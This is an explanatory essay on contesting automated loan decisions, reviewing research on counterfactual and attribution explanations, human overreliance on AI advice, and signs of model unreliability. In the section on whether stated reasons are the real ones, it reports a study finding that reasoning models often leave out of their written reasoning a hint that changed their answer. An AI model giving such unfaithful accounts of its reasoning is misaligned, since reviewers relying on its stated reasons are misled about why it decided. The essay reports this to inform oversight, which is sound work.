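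Total evidence also includes facts an applicant may prefer to leave out. If the woman had started missing payments before she fell ill, or kept missing them long after she recovered, her hospital papers would explain much less. A reviewer learns more by asking when she was ill and when she missed payments than by only checking that the papers are genuine.

Even with a complete file, no one can prove some mistakes at the time of the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a man who, on all the evidence, will default on his loan, but who later wins the lottery and repays it. The lender's prediction was wrong, but the man had no evidence to show that when the lender made it.

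### What explanations can prove

Applicants often hope to win an appeal by pointing to something in the explanation of their rejection that seems absurd because it contradicts what they expect from any sensible lender. Freiesleben and colleagues study three such expectations and ask what follows if a model violates one that is correct.

People expect a lender to treat very similar applicants alike, and a counterfactual explanation can reveal when it doesn't. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model made of nested yes-or-no questions, on 1,000 German loans and found a rejected applicant who had asked for 1,344. The model would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382. This gives him easy recourse, since he only has to request a slightly larger loan. It also gives him a ground for contesting the rejection, because if the two requests deserve the same decision, one of the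 two decisions is wrong, though it may be the approval.

The same paper illustrates this with a made-up model that has one input, scored from 0 to 1. The true chance of repayment equals the score, and the lender wants to approve people with a chance of at least 50%. The model approves everyone who scores between about 0.25 and 0.75 and rejects the rest. A woman who scores 0.2 learns that she would have got the loan with 0.26. She is right that similar people should get the same decision and that the model has made an error, but the error is the approval at 0.26. Her rejection was correct because her chance of repayment is only 20%.

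Similar people don't always deserve the same decision, either. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old because only the second can legally sign. Any lender with a 10% cut-off has to treat a person at 9.9% differently from one at 10.1%, however accurate its model is. So if a very small change in an applicant's details would have reversed the decision, that may show only that the applicant is a borderline case.

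People also expect that a higher income never hurts a loan application. A method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) can suggest that a model breaks this expectation. It creates artificial records similar to the applicant's, collects the model's estimate of the chance of repayment for each, and fits a simple formula to those estimates, with a weight for each input. If a higher income lowers the estimated chance in the formula, the model seems to be treating income wrongly.

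Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the model's estimate must then be wrong for at least one nearby record. LIME must vary the inputs independently, and the average squared gap between the formula and the model must be smaller than the variance that income contributes to the formula. To see why, suppose the model were right about everyone nearby. If the true chance of repayment never falls as income rises, the model's estimates would never fall either. Such estimates come closest to a falling line when they are flat, and even then the average squared gap is as large as the variance from income. If the gap is smaller, the model must be wrong about someone nearby.

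This proves even less than the counterfactual did, because a wrong estimate can still be on the right side of the cut-off. In the made-up model, someone who scores 0.6 would see that higher scores lower the estimated chance of repayment. Between scores of 0.5 and 0.7, the estimate falls from about 100% to 60%, while the true chance rises from 50% to 70%. Most of those estimates are wrong, but all of them are above the 50% cut-off, so the model correctly approves everybody in that range.

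Finally, people expect certain facts to be enough to settle a decision. They may believe, for instance, that anyone with large enough savings should get a loan. A method called Anchors looks for conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision for nearby records. On the German data, a simpler decision tree rejected all 83 applicants in its training data who had long loans and certain kinds of checking account. If some of those people also had large enough savings, the model's sufficient condition for rejection conflicts with the applicant's sufficient condition for approval.

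Suppose the model departs from its usual decision in a share $\delta$ of the nearby records that meet the anchor. The theorem shows that if more than a share $\delta$ of all nearby records meet both the anchor and the applicant's condition, the model must wrongly reject at least one record that meets both. That record might not be the applicant's.

But Freiesleben and colleagues show this with an example of a person who doesn't meet the expected condition himself. If an applicant does have the savings, and savings like hers are sufficient, then her rejection is wrong. She can see this from her savings and the rejection alone, without Anchors. It is harder for her to prove that the savings suffice whatever else is in her file. Few reasons in lending are that strong, since even a very high salary may not outweigh large debts.

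### Intuition and weak clues

These theorems assume that the applicant's expectation is correct. Selbst and Barocas had earlier asked what happens when it isn't, or when people have no expectation. An explanation describes what a model does, and they argue that people then rely on intuition to judge whether the model should do it.

People who know a field well can sometimes spot a model's mistake easily. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of pneumonia patients had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors could see at once that this was dangerous. Asthma patients watched their breathing and came to hospital early, and the staff treated them faster because they were at high risk. They did better because of this early care, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care could have sent home patients who depended on it.

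Selbst and Barocas then suppose that the model had instead linked the risk to skin cancer. No doctor could readily explain that link, and it would be hard to know whether it was a mistake or a discovery. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that people wouldn't think of, so reviewers who reject whatever seems strange will discard some of its best results.

People are also good at inventing explanations for what a model does. Another well-known model told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background of the photograph, which seems natural because wolves live in snowy places. While writing about it, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal was in the snow. They concluded that an explanation linking snow to huskies would have been equally convincing.

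The asthma case does show that an odd explanation can bear directly on one person. When the model rates an asthma patient as low risk, doctors can tell that this particular rating is wrong because they know why the pattern would fail for that patient. The explanation shows them where to apply their medical knowledge. Huang and Grote describe a similar case. A model rates Yaojun as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he is vegan. Vegans often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much of it. The explanation identifies the pattern that the model relied on, and his diagnosis is the evidence that the pattern doesn't fit him. The woman with the hospital papers could use an explanation in the same way.

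Selbst and Barocas would rather have developers document why a model has its rules, including the goals and constraints they worked under and the alternatives they rejected. Such records could show a reviewer that the developers never considered how illness affects repayment. But they are more useful for judging the model as a whole, and don't establish whether it was wrong about this applicant.

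Despite these doubts, an applicant might need only enough evidence to trigger a review. Whether an odd explanation, meaning one that contradicts a reasonable expectation, is enough depends on how often correct rejections also come with odd explanations. Suppose 10% of rejections are wrong, and 60% of those have odd explanations. If 50% of correct rejections have them too, an odd explanation raises the chance of error only from 10% to about 12%. If only 10% of correct rejections have them, it raises the chance to 40%, and the lender should review the decision.

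Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models are wrong somewhere, which suggests that odd explanations are common. In their German example, the model that rated the larger loan more favourably was right in only 68% of test cases. Seventy per cent of the borrowers in the data were good risks, so a lender could have been right slightly more often by approving everyone. An applicant who finds an odd explanation may have discovered a bad model, and the lender should want to know. But she still wouldn't know whether a good model would have approved her.

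### Objecting to the lender's standards

Some applicants object to the standards themselves. For example, a man may have an estimated default risk of 12%, with four percentage points coming from his postcode. His inputs are correct, all 20 models reject him, and people in his area do default more often. He has no new facts to offer, but he objects that the lender shouldn't hold his neighbours' defaults against him, even if they help to predict his own.

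Explanations are far more useful for this sort of objection, because the dispute is about what the model responds to. Huang and Grote argue that if changing only an inadmissible input would have reversed a lender's decision, that alone can be grounds for demanding that the lender revoke it. In Stewart's example, Maria is 58 and applies for a job. A screening system scores her application at 0.42, and she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This shows that the score depends on something closely tied to age, and the employer has to explain why that is legitimate. Because the new date is false, the change doesn't correct her record or prove that she would do the job well.

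The organisation shouldn't choose which inputs to vary, since it could avoid those likely to give embarrassing results. Testing them all is laborious, because a model might treat a person differently only for a combination of characteristics, such as being both white and male. Three suspect inputs with one alternative value each give seven combinations to try, and six give 63, more than Stewart's 50 queries would cover.

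An objection to the cut-off needs yet another kind of argument. An applicant with an 11% risk might say that a 10% limit is too strict because it doesn't account for the harm a refusal does her. Evidence about her own record can't settle that. She is asking the lender to give more weight to wrong refusals, and if it agreed, it would have to approve everyone else at 11% too.

Both objections need a norm, some rule or principle that the decision should satisfy. In *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer describe Algocate, an interactive tool that uses norms to gather evidence for and against a decision. Justifying a decision by norms differs from explaining it. According to Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (2026), an explanation tells people how a decision came about,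 while a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. For example, "Your postcode added four points" is an explanation. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to say why it may use postcodes.

Freiesleben and colleagues find Algocate hard to use in practice because someone has to write every norm in logical form and rank the strength of the possible arguments. Lenders' policies are rarely that complete. A reviewer judging one appeal can manage with less, such as a single rule against using postcodes and a test showing that the postcode changed the decision.

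If there is no written rule, the applicant first needs to learn the lender's reasons. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people who contest a decision need to know the rationale behind the system as well as how it works. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further, arguing that showing why a decision is correct serves contestability better than opening the algorithm to inspection. Their view is persuasive for the man with the wrong postcode, who already knows how the model handled his case. Relying on it would be risky for Aisha, because a lender can give good reasons for refusing people with heavy debts without noticing that its record of her debts is wrong.

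## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

In most experiments, explanations have not made people better at noticing when a model is wrong, and in several they made people agree with the model more often. They have helped mainly in tasks where the explanation makes the answer easy to check. Researchers can measure these effects because they know the right answers, whereas a lender's reviewer doesn't.

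### Why average accuracy can mislead

In the earlier example, a reviewer who acts on every doubt reverses 60 of a model's 100 wrong decisions and 180 of its 900 correct ones, for an accuracy of 78%. Suppose the lender adds explanations and, after reading them, the reviewer drops half of these doubts, justified or not. The reviewer now reverses 30 wrong decisions and 90 correct ones, and accuracy rises to 84%, still below the 90% the lender would get without a reviewer. This rise can make the explanations look effective even though the reviewer catches half as many mistakes as before.

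In general, if the model is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and the reviewer reverses a share $h$ of its wrong decisions and $f$ of its correct ones, the final accuracy is

$$(1-e)(1-f) + e\,h$$

If explanations lower $f$ and leave $h$ alone, the reviewer has improved. If both fall, the reviewer may just have become more willing to accept the model's output, and accuracy can still rise because the model is usually right. Researchers therefore have to report the two shares separately. A low $h$ means that reviewers often accept the model's output when it is wrong, which is called overreliance.

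In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies that had seemed to favour explanations, the model was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their accuracy. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time.

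### Early experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two of the facts or all eight.

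In the first experiment, the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But people who saw a formula were less likely than those who didn't to correct the two bad prices. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. When the researchers added a note that these apartments were unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People with a formula also corrected the mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model's.

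Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the model did about equally well, so that deferring to the model wouldn't by itself raise accuracy. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave a written argument for the logic questions. People helped by the model did better than people or the model alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve on showing only the model's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

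Perhaps people weren't thinking about the explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These obstacles reduced overreliance on the AI but didn't eliminate it, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

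Making people more suspicious in general could also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that Buçinca and colleagues' obstacles also made people accept fewer correct suggestions. This is the reverse of the agreeable reviewer's problem, since more suspicious people catch more mistakes but also doubt more correct suggestions.

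Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on AI help of all kinds and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Another meta-analysis, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), looked specifically at explanations. It found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that showing an explanation with the model's prediction helped no more than showing the prediction alone.

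### Experiments with fraud analysts

Professionals might make better use of explanations than people earning a few dollars online. Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations with three fraud analysts at an online retailer, where a model estimates the risk that a payment is fraudulent. The system decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to analysts, much as lenders do with borderline applications. The analysts were faster but much less accurate when they saw the model's score, and they recovered much of the lost accuracy when they also saw a feature attribution.

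Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts in a more realistic setting. The first study had used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, although only about 15% of the payments analysts review are fraudulent, and had counted every mistake equally. The new study measured the revenue lost through mistakes, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned, and let analysts pass a payment to a senior colleague. The analysts reviewed 500 payments in each condition. In two of the conditions, the explanations were fake and listed random or plainly irrelevant inputs, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

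| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Frauds caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 9.5% | 79 | 49% | 77% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% | 82% |
| Details, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 9.7% to 11.6% | 58 to 67 | 38% to 41% | 81% to 83% |
| Details, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 | 39% | 83% |
| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 | 30% | 81% |

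The analysts reviewed each payment almost half a minute faster with the score. Real explanations slowed them down again and brought no measurable benefit. The analysts also caught a smaller share of the frauds with explanations than with the score alone, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference could be due to chance. Average accuracy would not have shown any of this. Approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than any row of the table, but would have caught no fraud.

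The real explanations made the analysts feel better informed. They said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with them, compared with 24% with the score alone. The fake explanations had no such effect, so the analysts could evidently tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but the sensible ones didn't improve their decisions.

Three analysts are a very small sample, and they saw the explanations only after finishing the other conditions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 37 reviewers, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 reviews of cases that included both payments and loan data. The explanations were Shapley values, a common form of feature attribution. A program calculates an input's Shapley value by adding that input to different combinations of the others, measuring how much the model's output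 changes each time, and taking a weighted average of the changes. The result depends on what the program puts in place of a missing input, such as zero, the average or a value from another person's record. The researchers compared eight variants with a condition in which reviewers saw no explanation.

None of the eight explanations reliably improved accuracy. Three raised reviewers' confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5. The main results combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so explanations could have helped in some and harmed in others, as Bansal and colleagues found. Even so, a lender that asks its staff whether they like the explanations will probably get favorable answers about a tool that doesn't improve their decisions.

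### Explanations written by language models

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which might be easier to judge than a chart of inputs. Mishra and colleagues tested this with used-car listings. The model, GPT-5.1, used photographs and technical details to judge whether each asking price was reasonable or too high, and 240 people then made their own decisions. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. The researchers chose listings so that the model was right 75% of the time.

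Some people saw only the model's overall advice. Others also saw its separate outputs based on the photographs alone and the technical details alone. Half of each group also received written explanations.

| What people saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate advice | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
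| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate judgements. Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in appropriate reliance, meaning people more often followed the model when it was right or overruled it when it was wrong. But accuracy rose because people accepted more correct advice. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them. This difference is too small to show that explanations made people worse at finding mistakes, but there is no sign that they helped. Every group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all the advice, which was right 75% of the time.

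Showing people the model's separate judgements, one from the photographs and one from the technical details, had a clearer and more worrying effect. When the two judgements agreed, people who could see them rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who couldn't. Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen listings on which the model was equally accurate whether its judgements agreed or not. When the judgements conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

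A model could instead offer two possible answers and let the person choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on difficult questions where the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident. People saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

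About two thirds of the overall gain came from the minority of questions that the model could already answer. People also tended to settle on the first answer, even when the second was right. Because no group saw the two answers without explanations, the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed. The participants weren't experts, and experts might have caught more of the mistakes.

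In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 participants a language model's verdict on whether a claim was true. Participants could open the two documents the model had used, so they had something to check an explanation against. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third read no explanation.

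People followed 73% of the model's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Explanations didn't significantly change either figure or people's confidence in their decisions. So fluent explanations don't always raise confidence, at least when people can easily see the evidence. People said they had relied on the documents more often than on anything else. But everyone had access to the documents, so the study can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

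The explanations led people to read less. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment, but it would be riskier in an appeal, where the decisive fact may be in a document that the explanation doesn't mention.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

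*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people check the answer. In its main example, a program says that a maze has a way out. Someone who doubts this would have to solve the maze, which may take a long time. If the program also draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check is useful even if the program is often wrong, because people can accept the good routes and spend their effort on the rest. However, a bad route doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

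A feature attribution usually provides no such check. If a model calls a film review positive and highlights an enthusiastic first sentence, the highlight looks convincing even if the reviewer later says the film was terrible. People can also wrongly reject a correct answer because the model gives a bad reason for it. An explanation may still expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such cases are rare.

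Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three cases, people did just as well without the explanations. One of the 24 was a lending experiment. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, and the five successes involved tasks such as trivia questions and mazes, which differ from lending in many other ways.

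Vasconcelos and colleagues provide a better test because they varied how hard it was to check the AI's answers within a single task. Across five experiments, 731 people worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. For some people, the AI also drew its route, which passed through a wall when its answer was wrong. The drawing made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in large mazes, which were hard to solve, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.

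The same route written as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", didn't help at all. People would have had to trace every step, which was nearly as much work as solving the maze. In a small exploratory test, the drawing turned blue wherever the route went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that people over-rely on a model partly because they choose to save effort, and that they do so less when checking is easier or more is at stake.

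This can be put as a simple rule. If the model is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, catching a mistake is worth $b$, and a check that finds every mistake costs $c$, then checking is worthwhile when

$$e\,b > c$$

Suppose a lender could find good grounds to reverse one in ten rejections, and each reversal would earn it about $120 on average, as in the example of the woman with the hospital papers. Checking a rejected file is worth at most about $12 to the lender, which doesn't pay for much of a reviewer's time. A wrong refusal may cost the applicant far more, but the lender has little financial reason to consider her loss. Her file might therefore get a proper check only if an explanation makes checking it quicker.

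### What a reviewer can check about a loan

No explanation can let a reviewer verify a loan recommendation the way a drawn route lets them verify the solution to a maze, because nobody can check in advance whether an applicant will repay. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical inputs. The model recommends approving both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Judged by results, the reviewer was right to follow the model in the first case and wrong in the second, although no one could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge reviewers by whether they follow the model when it is more likely than they are to be right.

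In experiments with loan data, a researcher who judges by results counts a refusal as a mistake whenever the applicant would have repaid, even if the inputs warranted the refusal. An explanation of how the model used those inputs can't help a reviewer find that kind of mistake. So if explanations don't help reviewers in such an experiment, we learn little about whether they help with mistakes that a reviewer could find.

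Fraud review is a fairer test because a payment is already fraudulent or legitimate when the analyst sees it, and a call to the customer may settle which. Explanations didn't improve analysts' decisions there either, in a study by Amarasinghe and colleagues. A feature attribution might show that a new delivery address raised the score, but the analyst still has to find out why the address is new.

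A loan reviewer can check some of the facts behind an estimate. With the woman's feature attribution, for example, the reviewer knows to check the dates of her missed payments and how long she has been in her job. The fraud analysts also said in interviews that explanations helped them see which parts of a payment record to look at. They wanted the screen to highlight those parts and to show how the same inputs had related to past decisions.

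That is a plausible use for explanations in lending, but the experiments with fraud analysts give no evidence that it improves decisions. It also doesn't help with facts the model never used, such as the hospital stay.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can write a plausible reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, every explanation supported the model's verdict, even when the verdict was wrong. The stated reason may also have had little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the output.

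Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The share of cases in which it did was often below 20%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a sensible argument for the answer and no sign that a hint had changed it.

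Fok and Weld think that when someone has a single decision to make, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than how easily it lets them check the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out the argument afterwards, but a sound argument still shows that the answer is right. This is convincing for a maze, where a route that reaches the exit is correct however the program found it. It is less convincing for a loan, because the stated reasons can all be true without settling whether the applicant is a good enough risk.

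Unfaithful reasons are especially harmful in an appeal. Suppose the lender tells the woman that it refused her because of missed payments, and she sends her hospital papers. If the model's estimate depended mainly on her short time in her job, she has answered the wrong objection. The lender may also have recorded her starting date incorrectly, but neither she nor the reviewer has any reason to check it. The lender can test the reason it gave by running the model again without the missed payments. If the estimate hardly changes, the missed payments were not the reason for the refusal.

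## How can a reviewer tell that a model is unreliable for a given case?

A lender can compute four warning signs for an applicant: the estimate is close to the cut-off, equally good models give different estimates, the model learned from few similar people, or it has often been wrong about such people before. These signs help reviewers decide which files to examine more closely. But all four depend on the recorded inputs, so an estimate can show none of them and still be wrong because of a fact nobody recorded.

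### Estimates close to the cut-off

An applicant with an estimated default risk of 11% is just above a lender's 10% cut-off, so a small error or a minor new fact could change the decision. The lender can read the estimate this way only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 11% of applicants with an 11% estimate go on to default.

Some systems instead treat an estimate as uncertain when it is close to 50%. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, use a common measure called entropy,

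$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when it is a coin toss. This works well for a cut-off of 50%. With a cut-off of 10%, it selects the wrong files. An applicant at 40% has an entropy of 0.97 and the woman with the hospital papers, at 14%, has 0.58, so a reviewer would look at the 40% applicant first, although it would take far stronger evidence to approve that loan.

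How close an estimate must be to the cut-off for a review to matter depends on what the reviewer might find out. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting a person is exactly the loss they can be expected to prevent by changing the model's decision. If nothing they could say would move the estimate across the cut-off, the review has no value, however much they know. For example, if the facts that reviewers find can at most halve or double the odds of default, and the cut-off is 10%, a review could change the decision only for estimates between about 5% and 18%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) covers how to set such limits.

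Shah and colleagues tested their idea on 500 chest X-rays, using a model and five radiologists. They looked at the tenth of cases where a radiologist disagreed most with the model. When both kinds of mistake were equally bad, which puts the cut-off at 50%, the radiologist's opinion was too weak to change the best decision in 11% of those cases. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a missed condition, which puts the cut-off at 83%, the share rose to 97%, even though the radiologists knew no less.

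An estimate near the cut-off can still be accurate. The model may be right to put the applicant at 11%, and little money is at stake whichever way the decision goes. The model can also be badly wrong about someone far from the cut-off.

### How much evidence is behind the estimate

An estimated default risk of 14% might come from 50 similar borrowers, seven of whom defaulted, or from 5,000, of whom 700 did. A 99% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 6% to 31% in the first case and from about 13% to 15% in the second. Only the first interval includes the lender's 10% cut-off, so only in the first case could the true rate plausibly be below the cut-off, which would reverse the decision under the lender's own rule.

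Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, turned such intervals into a rule for referring cases. In the United States, donated kidneys normally go to patients in order of priority, but the organisations that place them sometimes skip the order when they fear that a kidney will spoil before anyone accepts it. The system estimates the chance that one of the first 100 offers will succeed, and recommends keeping to the order if that chance is above two thirds. It works like this:

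1. Two models made of readable rules each match the kidney to similar past ones.
2. Each model computes a 99% interval from how often patients accepted those past kidneys early.
3. If the whole interval is on one side of the cut-off, that model recommends an action. Otherwise it abstains.
4. The system refers the kidney if both models abstain or if they recommend opposite actions.

In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the system made the decision for 93.5% and referred the rest. The referred kidneys went to a more complex model, so the study doesn't show that doctors would have handled them well.

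The rule covers several warning signs. An interval is wide when there are few similar cases, and if none of a model's rules fits a kidney, the model uses an interval from 0% to 100%, which always includes the cut-off. A lender could likewise flag applicants who resemble nobody in its data. This would catch some applicants who are easy to judge, such as a person with enormous savings, and miss some whose records look ordinary but whose situations are very unusual. Agreement between the two models is also weak reassurance, because they learned from the same data.

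A model's past error rate for a given case depends on which past cases count as similar. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, call this the reference class problem. A loan applicant who has missed payments and started a new job can be grouped with people who missed payments, people in new jobs or people with her income, and each group has its own default rate. Counting only people who share all these traits gives a closer match but a smaller sample. Lenders also don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, partly solved this for US mortgages by checking whether refused applicants later fell behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity loans.

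### Right on average and wrong for a group

A model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be useless for some applicants. Suppose it estimates a 6% chance of default for each of 1,000 people and a 14% chance for each of another 1,000, and that 200 people in each group have short credit histories. The table shows how many would default if they all got loans.

| | Estimate of 6% (approved) | Estimate of 14% (rejected) |
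|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 44 of 800 (5.5%) | 124 of 800 (15.5%) |
| Short credit history | 16 of 200 (8%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Everyone | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

Both estimates are exactly right across the whole group. But among people with short histories, 8% default whichever estimate the model gives them, so the estimates don't show who in this group is riskier. The lender rejects 200 of these people even though their risk is below its own cut-off, and gives up about $100 on each.

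Blattner and Nelson found a milder version of this in US credit records from 2009 to 2017. By a standard measure of how well a score separates people who later default from those who don't, a widely used credit score did 9% worse for the poorest quarter of mortgage applicants than for the rest, and 7% worse for minority applicants than for others. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. Roughly half the gap came from what was in the credit files, for example because some people had few past loans. A reviewer might be able to get the missing information by asking for bank statements, whereas better modelling can't add it.

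A short credit history may not always cause this problem. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports a model that ranked 1,559 borrowers with thin files nearly as well as borrowers in general. Its estimates of default risk were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for thin-file borrowers, compared with 2.4 for all borrowers. But an error of 2.8 points is large for the thin-file group, because only 2.4% of them defaulted.

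### Facts the model never received

Suppose 1,000 past borrowers had exactly the same inputs as the woman, and 140 of them defaulted. The model's 14% is then calibrated and based on plenty of data. Suppose also that 40 of the 1,000 were in hospital when they missed their payments, and only three of those 40 (7.5%) defaulted. No warning sign based on the inputs can distinguish these 40 from the other 960, because their inputs are identical.

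A confident estimate therefore means that the lender has many records like hers, though those records may leave out something relevant. The same is true of approvals, since a man with an estimated risk of 2% may have lost his job yesterday.

### Showing people the model's confidence

Many designers have tried showing people how confident the model is, and some early results were encouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a study by Tschandl and colleagues (2020) in which doctors diagnosed patients more accurately when the AI's advice came with confidence scores.

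But better calibrated scores haven't reliably helped people more. Nalisnick and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated. They also describe experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to do better when the scores were skewed towards too much or too little confidence.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez's explanation, as summarised by Nalisnick and colleagues, is that people often know things the model doesn't, so they need to know how reliable the model is in cases they judge a certain way. For example, when a model gives loan applicants a 14% chance of default, a reviewer would benefit from learning that only 8% of those whom reviewers considered good risks defaulted. The 14% is an average that also includes the applicants whom reviewers didn't consider good risks.

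Displays of uncertainty can also discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people used a language model's answers to make decisions. Marking uncertainty word by word made them agree with the answers more often but did not make them better at finding errors. Marking uncertainty about the relationships stated in an answer led people to open fewer links and run fewer searches, and they reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty markings.

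*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on whether professionals are swayed by the arbitrary part of a score. At a selective US university, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two models in the same way, except that one was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, without the other score or any measure of uncertainty.

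Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The effect didn't grow consistently when the two scores were further apart. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions barely depended on which score the officers saw. But the data are also consistent with an effect of one percentage point, which would raise a typical applicant's chance of admission by a quarter, since only about 4% of these applicants got in.

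The officers may not have recognised that the scores were unreliable, either. They may have given them little weight because the university offered them as a rough guide to which files needed attention. Admission rates rose with the displayed score, but this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models were trained to predict the officers' own decisions. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, whereas a loan reviewer with little besides the estimate may well depend on it more.

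### Referring uncertain cases to people

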